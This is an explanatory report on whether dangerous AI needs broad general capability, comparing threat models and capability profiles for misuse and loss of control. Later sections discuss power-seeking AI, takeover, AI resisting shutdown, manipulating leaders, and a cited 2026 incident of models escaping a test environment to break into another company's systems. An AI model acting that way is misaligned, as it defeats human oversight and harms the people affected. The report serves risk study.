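# Whether dangerous AI needs broad general capability

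## What general, narrow and dangerous mean

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems are narrow, meaning they do one job, such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. Others are general, above all the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which work in almost any field that people write about. Much of the worry about catastrophic harm is about general systems, and people often use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across nearly all mental work, as shorthand for the point at which AI becomes dangerous. But people who study AI risk disagree about whether breadth is what makes a system dangerous.

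The answer affects which developers governments need to watch. If catastrophe requires breadth, governments can concentrate on the few organisations that can afford to build a leading general model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars from scratch. If it doesn't, the first catastrophe could involve a system that nobody calls general, built by a small team for an ordinary scientific purpose, and a regulator who watched only the largest models would miss it. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an opinion piece from a publication that covers AI, takes the second view. It predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else", but it treats AI escaping human control as a risk that does depend on AGI. The piece asserts both claims more than it argues for them, but it shows why a single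 yes or no is unlikely to answer the question.

### Breadth, depth and agency

People discussing "powerful AI" often conflate three properties that can occur separately. Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks and fields in which a system is competent. Depth is how well it performs within one field. Agency is the capacity to make plans and carry them out over many steps with little human help.

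Some safety researchers describe AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence, and picture AGI as the overlap of three circles. Generality here means breadth of skills, and intelligence means competence at a task, or depth. A robotic lawn mower has plenty of autonomy, since it crosses a garden for hours with nobody steering, but it has no other skills and little depth at mowing. The original AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold, has great depth in one domain but no autonomy and hardly any breadth. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have autonomy and depth but still lack breadth, so these researchers consider the risk of losing control of it negligible.

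That verdict on the car needs qualifying, because a car can kill people, and a criminal who took over the software of a whole fleet could kill many. The car's narrowness plausibly stops it from raising money, copying itself to other computers or talking its way past an engineer, because none of those tasks lies within its range. The example therefore covers only one kind of danger, and even there it assumes part of what this report examines.

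Unlike the other two properties, much of an AI system's agency can come from outside the model. Developers can add it with software called "scaffolding", which gives the model a memory, a web browser and a way to run commands. The system can then act, although the model's knowledge stays the same. An agent can also be skilled at a task without being able to keep working effectively for long. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats a comparison from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. With two hours to work, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figures illustrate the distinction but are not a current ranking.

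### General-purpose AI, narrow AI and AGI

The most widely shared definitions come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Its glossary defines general-purpose AI as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks. Narrow AI performs only one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. AGI is a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Unlike the three circles, this definition of AGI does not mention autonomy.

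General-purpose AI is a much lower standard than AGI, and dozens of existing products meet it. Someone who claims that catastrophe requires "general" AI might mean a system at least as versatile as today's chatbots, which already exists, or full AGI, in which case the danger is further off. People debating the subject often switch between these two meanings.

The line between general and narrow systems is also blurry at the narrow end. Bengio and colleagues list AlphaFold 3, a successor to the protein program above, and Evo 2, another biological model, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to several tasks, for example from predicting the structure of one protein to predicting how proteins interact. AlphaFold is also a common example of a narrow system. Both descriptions are fair, because breadth depends on how finely one divides up the tasks, and a structural biologist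 sees several tasks where a lawyer sees one. Here a specialised (or narrow) system means one built for a single task or a small family of tasks, which includes these biological models, though legislators have drawn the line in other places.

A narrow product can also use a broad model. A customer-service chatbot may run on a general-purpose model that its seller rents from another company and restricts to questions about refunds. The underlying model may still be able to answer questions about organic chemistry.

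### Why a language model is a polymath

Here, a polymath is a system with expert-like knowledge of many fields at once. Large language models fit this description, although their developers did not teach them each field separately. In pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, developers feed it billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. The model predicts what comes next in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Knowing some pharmacology or law helps the model predict the text of a pharmacology paper or a court judgment. Because the training text comes from every field, this process favours a model that knows something about all of them.

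A language model's breadth is a by-product of training on text that covers many subjects. Its developer has to do extra work to leave a subject out, for instance by filtering the text, whereas a chess program covers only chess unless its developer does extra work to add another subject.

Models know less about subjects that are thinly covered in their training data, as expected if their breadth comes from that data. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. Calling models "polymaths" also implies more than broad knowledge. People admire human polymaths for applying ideas from one field to another, and a system could know many fields without doing that. How much current models do it is an empirical question.

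### Jagged and strange

A system can have broad knowledge and still be better at some tasks than others. Researchers use "jaggedness" to mean strong performance on some tasks and weak performance on others that people find no harder. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) repeats an attribution of the term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A related term, the "jagged technological frontier", comes from a 2023 field experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to AI. The consultants did substantially better on some realistic tasks and worse on others that looked similar.

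A model's weak spots are local and hard for users to see. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error. A model can answer one question correctly, then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same, and a small change in wording or formatting can flip the result. Average scores hide this variation. Examples date quickly, and those in the *International AI Safety Report* rest on evidence from before December 2025, when systems that could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. The gap between software and physical tasks was still wide in 2026. According to Stanford's AI Index for that year, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks, while scores on software tasks kept rising rapidly.

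Jaggedness has no settled explanation. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes it to missing abilities, among them metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and cognitive flexibility. Competent adults use such abilities to make up for their weak points, as when a student who procrastinates gets a D on the midterm and then works harder. The paper offers this as a presumption, and *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* gives a reason to be cautious about any such account, which is that researchers rarely know which intermediate results a task requires of a large model, or whether the model computes and keeps them. That paper therefore uses an artificial two-layer task whose rules are fully known. It trains small networks on the upper layer alone and tests what they learn about the lower one. The method gives clear answers about small networks, but it remains open how far those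 answers apply to a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time).

Whatever its cause, jaggedness makes it unsafe to judge an AI system's general ability from its performance on one task. We can usually assume that a person who can write a chemistry thesis can also count the flasks on the bench, but an AI system that can write the thesis may fail to count the flasks. Nor does a silly mistake show that the system is generally incompetent.

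*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel, turns this observation into an argument against what it calls the linear model of intelligence. This model places every mind on one scale, and AI climbs it from narrow systems through human-level AGI to superintelligence, which exceeds people in virtually all domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no such scale exists. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to list and weight them. If someone builds a formula for overall intelligence, someone else can probably build another, about as plausible, that ranks the same systems differently. Human beings can't serve as the measure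 either, because they are very bad at many things the usual tests leave out, such as detecting electric fields in water or working out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's distinction between "savant" systems and superintelligent ones. A savant system far exceeds people in at least one area but falls well below them in others, while a superintelligence would have no significant deficits. Schneider classes today's chatbots as savants, although their abilities are much broader than a chess program's, and she warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be surprised. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also distinguish "familiar" intelligence, which thinks as we do, from "strange" intelligence, which reaches similar results in different ways and so fails at different things.

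Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main evidence is the adversarial example, a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference but an image-recognition program mislabels it. Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to features of the image that people do not see, though critics took such errors as proof that the programs understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre error shows a blind spot but does not, on its own, show a lack of general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it. Likewise, they argue that a high score on an IQ test does not support any conclusion about abilities outside the kind of puzzle the test contains.

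The argument is sound for single tests, but a critic could fairly reply that failures add up. A system that keeps failing at long projects of every kind has a limitation that matters, whatever we call it. We also need evidence, not just philosophical argument, to settle how far the many dimensions of ability vary independently. But if the philosophers are right that there is "no sharp break between the narrow and the general", then asking whether a dangerous system must be general requires a threshold on a scale that nobody can draw. It is more useful to ask which abilities a given catastrophe would need, and whether a system could have those without most others.

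### Dangerous in whose hands

Risk is usually defined as a combination of a harm's probability and its severity. This section concerns the most severe harms: mass deaths, the breakdown of services that whole societies depend on, or people losing the ability to correct the AI systems they have built. To explain how a skill could lead to such a harm, analysts write a threat model, which describes who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and with what abilities and resources. They can then derive a capability profile, the set of skills the harm requires and the level needed in each. An AI system also has a capability profile, and much of the dispute over narrow AI is about how closely the system's profile matches the one the harm requires.

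Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than without it. Researchers measure it by giving one group access to the system and another group, say, only the internet, then comparing their results. Propensity is what a system tends to do, rather than what it can do. Two models with identical skills differ in propensity if one refuses a harmful request and the other complies, or if one stays within its instructions and the other works around them.

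These terms apply differently to the two main routes to catastrophe, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a person uses AI to cause harm deliberately. In loss of control, AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct them. The two can overlap, since someone might deliberately release an autonomous agent that later escapes everyone's control, including its maker's. Definitions can also settle in advance whether narrow AI could be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues describe a loss of control scenario as one in which "general-purpose" systems operate outside anyone's control, so in their usage a narrow system could not cause one. But their glossary also defines passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that human control gradually weakens, and that definition does not require the systems to be general.

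When a person misuses AI, they supply the purpose and can supply many of the skills the AI lacks. An expert who already has most of the skills in a capability profile may need AI for only one of them, so a deep, narrow tool with no agency could be enough. A novice needs help with more of the profile, so a broad system can contribute more. When AI systems act against everyone's wishes, no one knowingly supplies what they lack. The systems have to cover the profile themselves, alone or together, or get help from people who do not realise what they are helping with.

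## What each threat would require of an AI system

To work out what an AI system would have to contribute to a catastrophe, analysts choose a catastrophe and an actor who might want it, split the route to it into steps, and ask which steps the actor could already manage. The AI would have to supply whatever the actor lacks for the remaining steps.

### From a list of skills to a capability profile

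*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave an early list of nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. At the time, most tests of AI models covered things like bias, truthfulness and toxic language. The nine were hacking, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, planning over long periods, developing AI, situational awareness (a model's knowledge that it is a model, and of whether people are testing it or using it for real) and self-proliferation (breaking out of its computer environment, earning money and running other AI systems). The paper covered extreme harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

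No single threat requires all nine capabilities. Situational awareness would help a system evade its developers, but it would not help a terrorist who wants scientific advice. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities, and they called for research into which combinations would be worst. They added that a user can sometimes supply a missing capability, or get it from hired online workers or another AI system. A model with only one or two of the nine could therefore still provide the ones that someone lacks. Shevlane and colleagues did not extend this point to narrow AI, because they considered only general-purpose models.

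More recent work starts from scenarios. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a six-step method that they developed on hacking. They first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Hacking alone gave 560 combinations, which they cut down to the realistic and important ones. They split each scenario into parts that an expert could estimate, and put numbers on those parts for attackers who use little or no AI. Then they pick evidence about AI systems, mostly benchmark scores, ask experts how each part would change if the attackers had a system with a given score, and combine the answers in a simulation. In outline, they estimate:

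harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

AI could raise any of the four terms. To estimate the third, the researchers might name a coding task and ask an expert how likely a criminal group would be to complete a particular step using a model that could reliably do that task but none harder. As a check, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. That is reassuring about hacking, where experts can learn from many past cases, but the result may not carry over to threats that have never happened.

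An AI's capability profile matters most for the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of two steps and a 10% chance of completing a third, which is the bottleneck. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. An AI that made one of the easy steps certain would raise this to 9%. An AI that helped only with the hard step, raising it to 50%, would multiply the chance of success by five, to about 41%.

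Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks for *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) and identified seven typical patterns of attack. They used incident records and expert estimates to find the stages that required the most time, effort or knowledge from attackers. They distinguish AI that lets people do things beyond their own skill from AI that lets them do the same things faster and more often. A system needs very little breadth to make attacks faster and more frequent, since automating one slow stage can be enough.

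*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's wider safety plan, which turns threat models into capability thresholds. A threshold is the level at which access to a model would significantly increase an actor's ability to do severe harm, beyond what existing tools allow. Developers then test models on safe stand-in tasks to see how close they are to the threshold. Shah and colleagues admit that thresholds are hard to pin down. For example, if a threshold refers to helping an amateur "meaningfully", someone has to decide how much help that is. Nor can anyone ethically carry out the whole dangerous project as a test. Shah and colleagues also expect thresholds to move as society adapts to AI, so an accurate profile may be wrong within two years.

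It also matters whose abilities the testers count. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that runs further tests on a model only if initial tests show it has all of the "enabling capabilities" for a threat scenario. This works if the list contains only the capabilities the actor lacks. If it contains every capability the threat requires, the developer would clear every specialised tool, including one that gives an expert the only capability they lack.

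Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (August 2026). The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to reach, not how bad it is. A state, a criminal group or a laboratory already has some rungs, such as expertise, money, staff, materials, legal authority or an audience, and AI can add others. Musheno wants evaluators to report how much closer a model brings a named actor to a named outcome, what physical and human obstacles remain, and whether the same skill would also help defenders.

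The ladder helps explain why actors differ, but it ranks them on a single scale, and more of one resource often can't make up for a lack of another. A brilliant scientist without materials is stuck, and so is a well-equipped laboratory where nobody can plan the project. A profile therefore needs a separate level for each skill.

### A worked example

The following example is an illustration, and all of its numbers are invented. Suppose a harmful project requires science at level 8, planning at level 6 and execution at level 5, or (8, 6, 5) for short. For each skill, the level that counts is the best one available among the actor and the actor's tools. The project is feasible if, for every skill,

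max(actor's level, each tool's level) ≥ required level

There are two tools, a specialised scientific system with levels (9, 0, 0) and a general model with levels (7, 6, 5). Two people might use them, an expert with levels (6, 7, 6) and a novice with levels (1, 3, 4).

| Combination | Best available levels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised tool alone | (9, 0, 0) | Fails on planning and execution |
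| Expert alone | (6, 7, 6) | Fails on science |
| Expert with specialised tool | (9, 7, 6) | Succeeds |
| Expert with general model | (7, 7, 6) | Fails on science |
| Novice with specialised tool | (9, 3, 4) | Fails on planning and execution |
| Novice with general model | (7, 6, 5) | Fails on science |
| Novice with both tools | (9, 6, 5) | Succeeds |

The specialised tool can't do anything by itself, but the expert succeeds only with it. The novice needs both tools, which together reach (9, 6, 5) on their own, so the novice adds only the wish to do harm and access to the tools. If the general model could operate the specialised one and had its own reason to carry out the project, it would meet the profile without a human, and the example would be one of loss of control instead of misuse.

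The results are also sensitive to small changes. If the general model's science score rose from 7 to 8, it would meet the whole profile alone, and the specialised tool would no longer matter. Whether narrow systems add to the danger therefore depends partly on how far they lead general models in the hardest skill, which could vary by field and by year.

Real projects break the example's rule. Some skills help only in combination. The rule gives a novice with the specialised tool the full benefit of the tool's 9 in science, but a novice may not know what to ask it or notice when its answer is wrong. Murray and colleagues similarly point out that a capability can be harmless when judged alone but worrying alongside another. The rule can also be too strict, because two people at level 7 may together solve a problem that neither could solve alone.

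Success is also a matter of probability, but the rule treats it as pass or fail. An actor just short of the required level might succeed in one attempt out of twenty. With forty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A tool that only lets an actor make more attempts could therefore matter as much as one that makes the actor more capable.

Even a risk model that uses probabilities can go wrong if it treats the steps as independent. If three steps each have a 50% chance of success and are independent, the chance of completing all three is 12.5%. But if whatever makes an actor succeed at one step also makes them succeed at the others, the chance could be as high as 50%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models assume independence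 and that the assumption is "rarely justified". Ten quantities have 45 pairs that might be related, and analysts seldom have the data to estimate every relationship. The problem is probably worse for general AI models than for narrow tools, because one general model may help with every step, so that improving it makes all the steps easier at the same time.

The example also leaves out materials, money and defenders, and it assumes that a 7 means the same thing for a person and a machine. There may be no neutral way to assign such numbers, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument about scales suggests. The example shows that it is logically possible for a system to be necessary for a catastrophe without being able to cause one, but it doesn't show how often real threats have this structure.

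### The profiles of eight threats

The table profiles each of the main threats. The judgements about breadth are inferences from the rest of each profile, not measurements.

| Threat | What the AI would have to supply | What would have to come from elsewhere | Breadth the AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse by experts | Great depth in one or a few scientific tasks | Trained staff, a laboratory, materials, a plan | Low |
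| Biological misuse by novices | Expert advice on the whole project, including teaching and troubleshooting | Materials, equipment, hands-on work | Moderate |
| Large-scale hacking | Either whole operations over many steps, or the discovery of software flaws at an extreme rate | A purpose and, for flaw-finding alone, people able to use the flaws | Moderate for whole operations, low for flaw-finding |
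| Mass persuasion | Persuasion that costs far less per person than existing methods | An audience and a way to reach it | Moderate |
| Military and nuclear decision systems | Very little, since a trusted error could be enough | Weapons, authority, people who rely on the output | Very low |
| Automated AI research | Programming, experiment design and long independent work | Computing power, training data, tests | Low to moderate, but the product could be general |
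| Seizure of power by a small group | Obedient substitutes for many kinds of worker | A starting position, such as office, wealth or control of AI | High in total, perhaps spread over many systems |
| Loss of control | Superiority at some tasks that bring power, planning, and an understanding of power | Only help from people who do not realise what they are helping with | Broad understanding, but not superiority at everything |

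Several of the rows come from *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024). Holden Karnofsky wrote it as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and he discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. A tripwire is a capability that should require a developer to have strong protections in place, even if that delays a model. Karnofsky looked for capabilities that might arrive fairly soon and could lead to disasters costing more than $10 billion or, with a lower probability, more than $100 billion. He proposes six: advising a novice on a chemical or biological weapon, improving a state's weapons programme, making persuasion much cheaper, raising a mid-level state's hacking ability to that of the top states, finding software flaws much faster, and automating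 AI research. He stresses that the list is a starting point and that others still need to check his reasoning.

To keep the scenarios concrete, Karnofsky mostly asks what could happen if an AI had the mental abilities of one type of human expert and many people could run copies of it. Such an AI would not be a narrow system, because a human expert also knows how to plan a week's work, explain a mistake and notice that a result looks odd. AI abilities are uneven, so a system could match the expert at science but lack these ordinary abilities, in which case it would be dangerous only when used by people who have them.

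### Biology and hacking

In biology, the requirements differ sharply between novices and experts. Karnofsky's novice has a college education, some time and money, and no deep relevant expertise. The AI would have to replace one or more expert advisers for the whole project. It would need to know more than one branch of science, explain things to a beginner, interpret what the beginner reports or photographs, and suggest what to do when something fails. It would not need knowledge unrelated to the project, such as law or poetry. The novice would still have to get the materials and do the physical work, and CSIS notes that trials have found that AI helps with written protocols but have not found a significant effect on completing laboratory work.

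For experts, Karnofsky sets the bar at helping a moderately resourced state programme do at least as well as a well-resourced team of top experts could in 2023. An AI could do this by acting like a team of leading scientists, which again takes considerable breadth, or by being a scientific tool that removes one hard obstacle, as with the expert and the specialised tool in the worked example. Karnofsky mentions biological design tools here but leaves separate tripwires for specialised tools to later work, so his six tripwires cover narrow AI less completely than chatbots.

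Hacking also has a broad profile and a narrow one. The broad one covers whole operations, such as breaking into a well-defended network, moving through it and disabling power or water plants on a large scale. Karnofsky limits this to work that an attacker can do remotely, which avoids most of the physical obstacles to a biological attack. An AI would need skill in many kinds of software, and agency if no human team were directing it, but it could know almost nothing outside computing. CSIS cites a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems, as a case where AI carried out much of an attack by itself.

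The narrow profile is finding flaws in software. Karnofsky doubts that this alone is a major danger, because software makers could use the same AI to find and repair flaws first, and an attacker needs much more than a flaw. But AI could find serious flaws faster than people can repair them. He cites the NotPetya attack of 2017, which relied largely on two exploits (ready-made methods of using flaws) and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. If exploits like these became far more common and defences didn't keep up, he thinks the damage could plausibly reach tens of billions of dollars a year. He also considers the overall case for catastrophic damage weaker for hacking than for some of his other tripwires. He made that judgement in 2024, before the incidents of 2026.

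In both fields, then, a narrow tool is most useful to people who are already skilled. There are fewer of them, which lowers the number of attackers in Murray and colleagues' formula, but each has a better chance of success and may do more damage. A broad model adds attackers, but the profiles alone don't show which effect is larger.

### Persuasion and military decisions

Karnofsky measures mass persuasion by the number of people who change their vote or take some other action per dollar spent. An AI might do well on this measure by chatting with each person, learning what matters to them and adapting its arguments. Shah and colleagues add that an AI could hold such conversations with many people at once and never tire. Because a voter may bring up a hospital bill, a football result or a verse of scripture, a persuasive conversational system probably needs fairly broad capabilities, even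 if persuasion is the only thing it does unusually well.

Political influence is usually limited by access to an audience and a platform rather than by skill at persuading, according to CSIS, which observes that AI can already produce propaganda in bulk. A government with its own television stations, or a company that runs a popular chatbot, has both an audience and a platform, while an unknown group with the same AI might have neither. It is also harder to say what the catastrophe would be. Karnofsky names the systematic manipulation of elections but concedes that such damage is difficult to quantify.

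Military and nuclear decision systems are unusual because the AI might do harm by being bad at its job. The danger comes from the authority that people give the system. A program that only classifies radar signals could contribute to a nuclear war if it mistook something harmless for an attack and commanders had only minutes to decide whether to believe it. It would not need agency, breadth or great depth. Jackson and colleagues describe a risk assessment method, developed by Wisakanto and others, that searches for hazards from incompetence as well as competence. Both searches are necessary, because testing for impressive skills alone would not reveal the danger from the radar program.

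Shah and colleagues think that severe harm from honest mistakes is much less likely than harm from misuse or from AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' wishes. A few well-meant actions could cause a catastrophe only in rare situations, and governments can keep AI out of them. In 2024, the leaders of the United States and China affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This reasonably addresses the final decision, but a human with formal control can still depend on a machine's account of what is happening. CSIS therefore recommends testing whether human judgement remains meaningful when AI ranks threats, suggests options and leaves less time to think. It treats building a nuclear weapon as a separate matter. AI might help states that already have scientists and industry to build one, but it cannot give an ordinary person the materials or facilities.

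### How a narrow AI researcher could build a general system

Although automated AI research is not a catastrophe in itself, the table includes it because a system with a limited range of skills could use them to create a system with a much wider range.

A narrow AI system could build a general model because a general model gets its breadth from its training text, not from its builders. The builders' own skills are much narrower, mainly programming, running large computing jobs, designing experiments and interpreting the results. An AI system with those skills and few others could propose a change to how models learn, train a small model with that change, and score it on existing tests in law, medicine and dozens of other subjects. If the scores rose, the system would keep the change and try another. After many rounds, it could apply the best changes to a large training run on text from every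 field. The new model would be broad, although the system that built it might have failed most of the tests.

The narrow system would need others to provide chips and electricity, text written by people in every field, tests with answers from human specialists, and access to all of these. Because a leading model needs so much computing power, this route to danger would probably depend on the companies that already build general systems.

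Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research has two alternative conditions. One is that AI can do all the tasks of a leading company's main research teams at a similar cost. A system that met this condition would hardly be as narrow as a chess program, since researchers also decide which ideas deserve a costly experiment, coordinate with each other and deal with unexpected failures. Karnofsky regards success at AI research as a sign of general problem-solving ability. The other condition is that AI greatly accelerates progress compared with 2022–2024 "by any mechanism". A system with an odd and partial set of skills could meet this condition, for example by being superhuman at improving training methods while people did everything else. So the argument that a narrow system could be enough is stronger when humans remain involved than when the AI has to run the whole laboratory.

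The leading teams have at most a few hundred researchers each, and Karnofsky estimates that AI able to replace them could amount to adding hundreds of thousands more. Progress would probably speed up by a smaller proportion, because the new researchers would compete for chips to run their experiments. Still, he thinks a dramatic acceleration is possible. He also thinks AI research may be automated before other sciences, because developers are keen to automate their own work, experiments give quick feedback and little of the work is physical. If AI research sped up enough, it could produce systems with the profiles in the table's other rows before anyone had prepared protections against them. It could also give one company or country a large lead.

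### Seizure of power and loss of control

People who try to seize a country usually need many others to cooperate, such as soldiers, police, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse. AI could make refusal less of an obstacle. Shah and colleagues observe that as AI automates more real-world actions, a bad actor depends less on other people. Grey and Segerie (2025) likewise argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI could let one motivated person do what used to take teams of experts and large resources.

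This profile is more speculative than those for biology and hacking because it rests on general remarks rather than a worked threat model. The AI would have to replace people in many different roles and obey orders that many of them would reject. That requires broad capability overall, but no single system needs all of it. One system could steer drones, another could monitor communications and a third could handle administration, with humans making the plan. The requirements also depend on the group's starting position. A head of government who already commands the army may need AI only to replace the few units that would disobey, whereas the staff of a private company would need far more.

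When AI systems themselves take power, no group of humans supplies the plan. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the most careful profile of this threat. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, describes systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
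- Agentic planning means that it makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that its model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

The first property requires superiority only at "some set of tasks", which is a weaker condition than many summaries of Carlsmith's argument suggest. He says explicitly that the threat doesn't depend on AGI or superintelligence. A system that was superhuman at hacking and persuasion but very bad at chemistry could qualify. So could many smaller systems that interact, provided that together they almost fully automate the tasks.

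Breadth matters mainly for the third property, strategic awareness. A system with it could answer questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could. That takes some knowledge of computers, institutions and human behaviour. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as an agentic planner because it plans ahead in pursuit of a goal. But its model of the world contains only the Go board, so it can't represent the possibility that someone could switch it off. He doubts that self-driving cars have strategic awareness either. Today's language models have plenty of the relevant knowledge, but to qualify they would have to use it to choose their own actions. Carlsmith notes that writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't by itself mean a model is planning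 anything.

Carlsmith deliberately chose three undemanding properties that a dangerous system would need to have. He accepts that some systems could have them without posing much of a threat, even in large numbers, and he doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient. The properties also concern only what a system can do, not whether it would have a reason to seek power. A system could have all three while being far from general in its skills, so long as it understands enough of the world to see how power would be useful. It might then get the skills it lacks from specialised tools, as the general model did in the worked example.

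## Arguments over whether catastrophe requires generality

Carlsmith's three properties allow for a dangerous system that is bad at most things. Some writers go further and argue that a catastrophe could happen without a general system. Their critics reply that a system without broad competence would fail as soon as it met a problem outside its field. The two sides often have different catastrophes in mind. Showing that AI could not take over the world unaided, for example, does not rule out a catastrophe in which a person uses a good scientific tool to kill people.

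### Abilities that matter and abilities that don't

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the argument that an AGI could become superintelligent and that a superintelligence could take over the world. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, pointed out that superintelligence matters to this argument only because it would include the abilities needed for a takeover. An AI with only those abilities would be just as worrying. Sotala calls them "crucial capabilities" and discusses three: social manipulation, hacking and biological warfare. How good an AI would have to be at each depends partly on the world around it. Better defences against disease, for example, make a biological attack harder. In some positions an AI would hardly need any skill, just as a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start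 a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

Sotala also considers disasters short of a takeover. Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is enough superiority to dominate the world completely. Sotala adds a "major strategic advantage", enough to cause serious global harm with ten million or more deaths. An AI that expected competition from other AIs might act with only this lesser advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 10% chance of success today. Another year of preparation would raise that to 40%, but there is an 80% chance that a rival would act first during that year and ruin its plans. Waiting would give it only an 8% chance of success (0.2 × 0.4), so it does better to act now, and even a failed attempt could kill millions.

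A weak system could therefore cause a catastrophe, but a weak system can still be general. Sotala's own example is a "dumb" AGI. He shows that an AI need not be superhuman at everything, but it might still need a broad base of ordinary capabilities to have the crucial ones. Social manipulation, like mass persuasion, probably needs such a base.

The Nintil blog essay *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that an AI with a destructive goal could be dangerous because of its speed, memory and planning, even without self-replicating nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement or superhuman manipulation. Such an AI would need to understand the world better than people do only in areas that matter for competing over resources. It would not have to write poetry or fold clothes, just as an army can win without being better than its enemy in every respect. But the essay then invites readers to imagine a system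 that can do any mental task a living human can, a hundred times faster. Its scenarios therefore show what a general system could do without exotic technology, and a narrower system might not be able to do the same.

### Substituting one strength for another

Another argument is that "human-level" is the wrong threshold, because a machine can reach the same result as a person with a different mix of skills. The first chess programs to beat the best grandmasters probably judged positions less well than their opponents, but made up for it by searching through far more moves. Go programs that could beat the best players had a glaring weakness that much weaker players later used to defeat them. Before those programs existed, an expert might well have said that beating a champion required the skill they lacked.

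If this is right, the fact that an AI lacks some human ability is reassuring only when the threat requires that ability and the AI has no substitute for it. For example, an AI scientist with poor taste in research questions might make up for it by trying every promising question at once.

But board games are unusually favourable to substitution. The rules never change, the result is always clear, and each practice game takes so little computing that the program can play millions. An AI scientist that tried everything would need laboratory time and materials for each attempt. Any step without a substitute also limits the whole project. If AI did 90% of research work instantly but people still did the other 10% at their old speed, research would go at most ten times as fast.

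The Go example is also less alarming in one way, because people won once they had found the weakness. Determined opponents would have many chances to find weaknesses in an AI that had to hold power against them for years, but far fewer against an attack that needed to succeed only once.

A law against building dangerous AI would have to define the threshold of capability at which AI becomes dangerous. Some people who have thought about such a law argue that human-level generality is too late a threshold. Computers already far exceed people in memory and speed, so a system that caught up in the areas where people are still better would be well ahead of them overall. A system that was superhuman at strategy and persuasion might be dangerous much earlier, because it could manipulate leaders into a nuclear war even if it could not recognise a picture or control a robot.

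The leaders would not notice the system manipulating them, so no one would have to help it knowingly. But the system is less narrow than it looks, because it would need to know a good deal about politics, military affairs and psychology. The main things it lacks are senses and a body.

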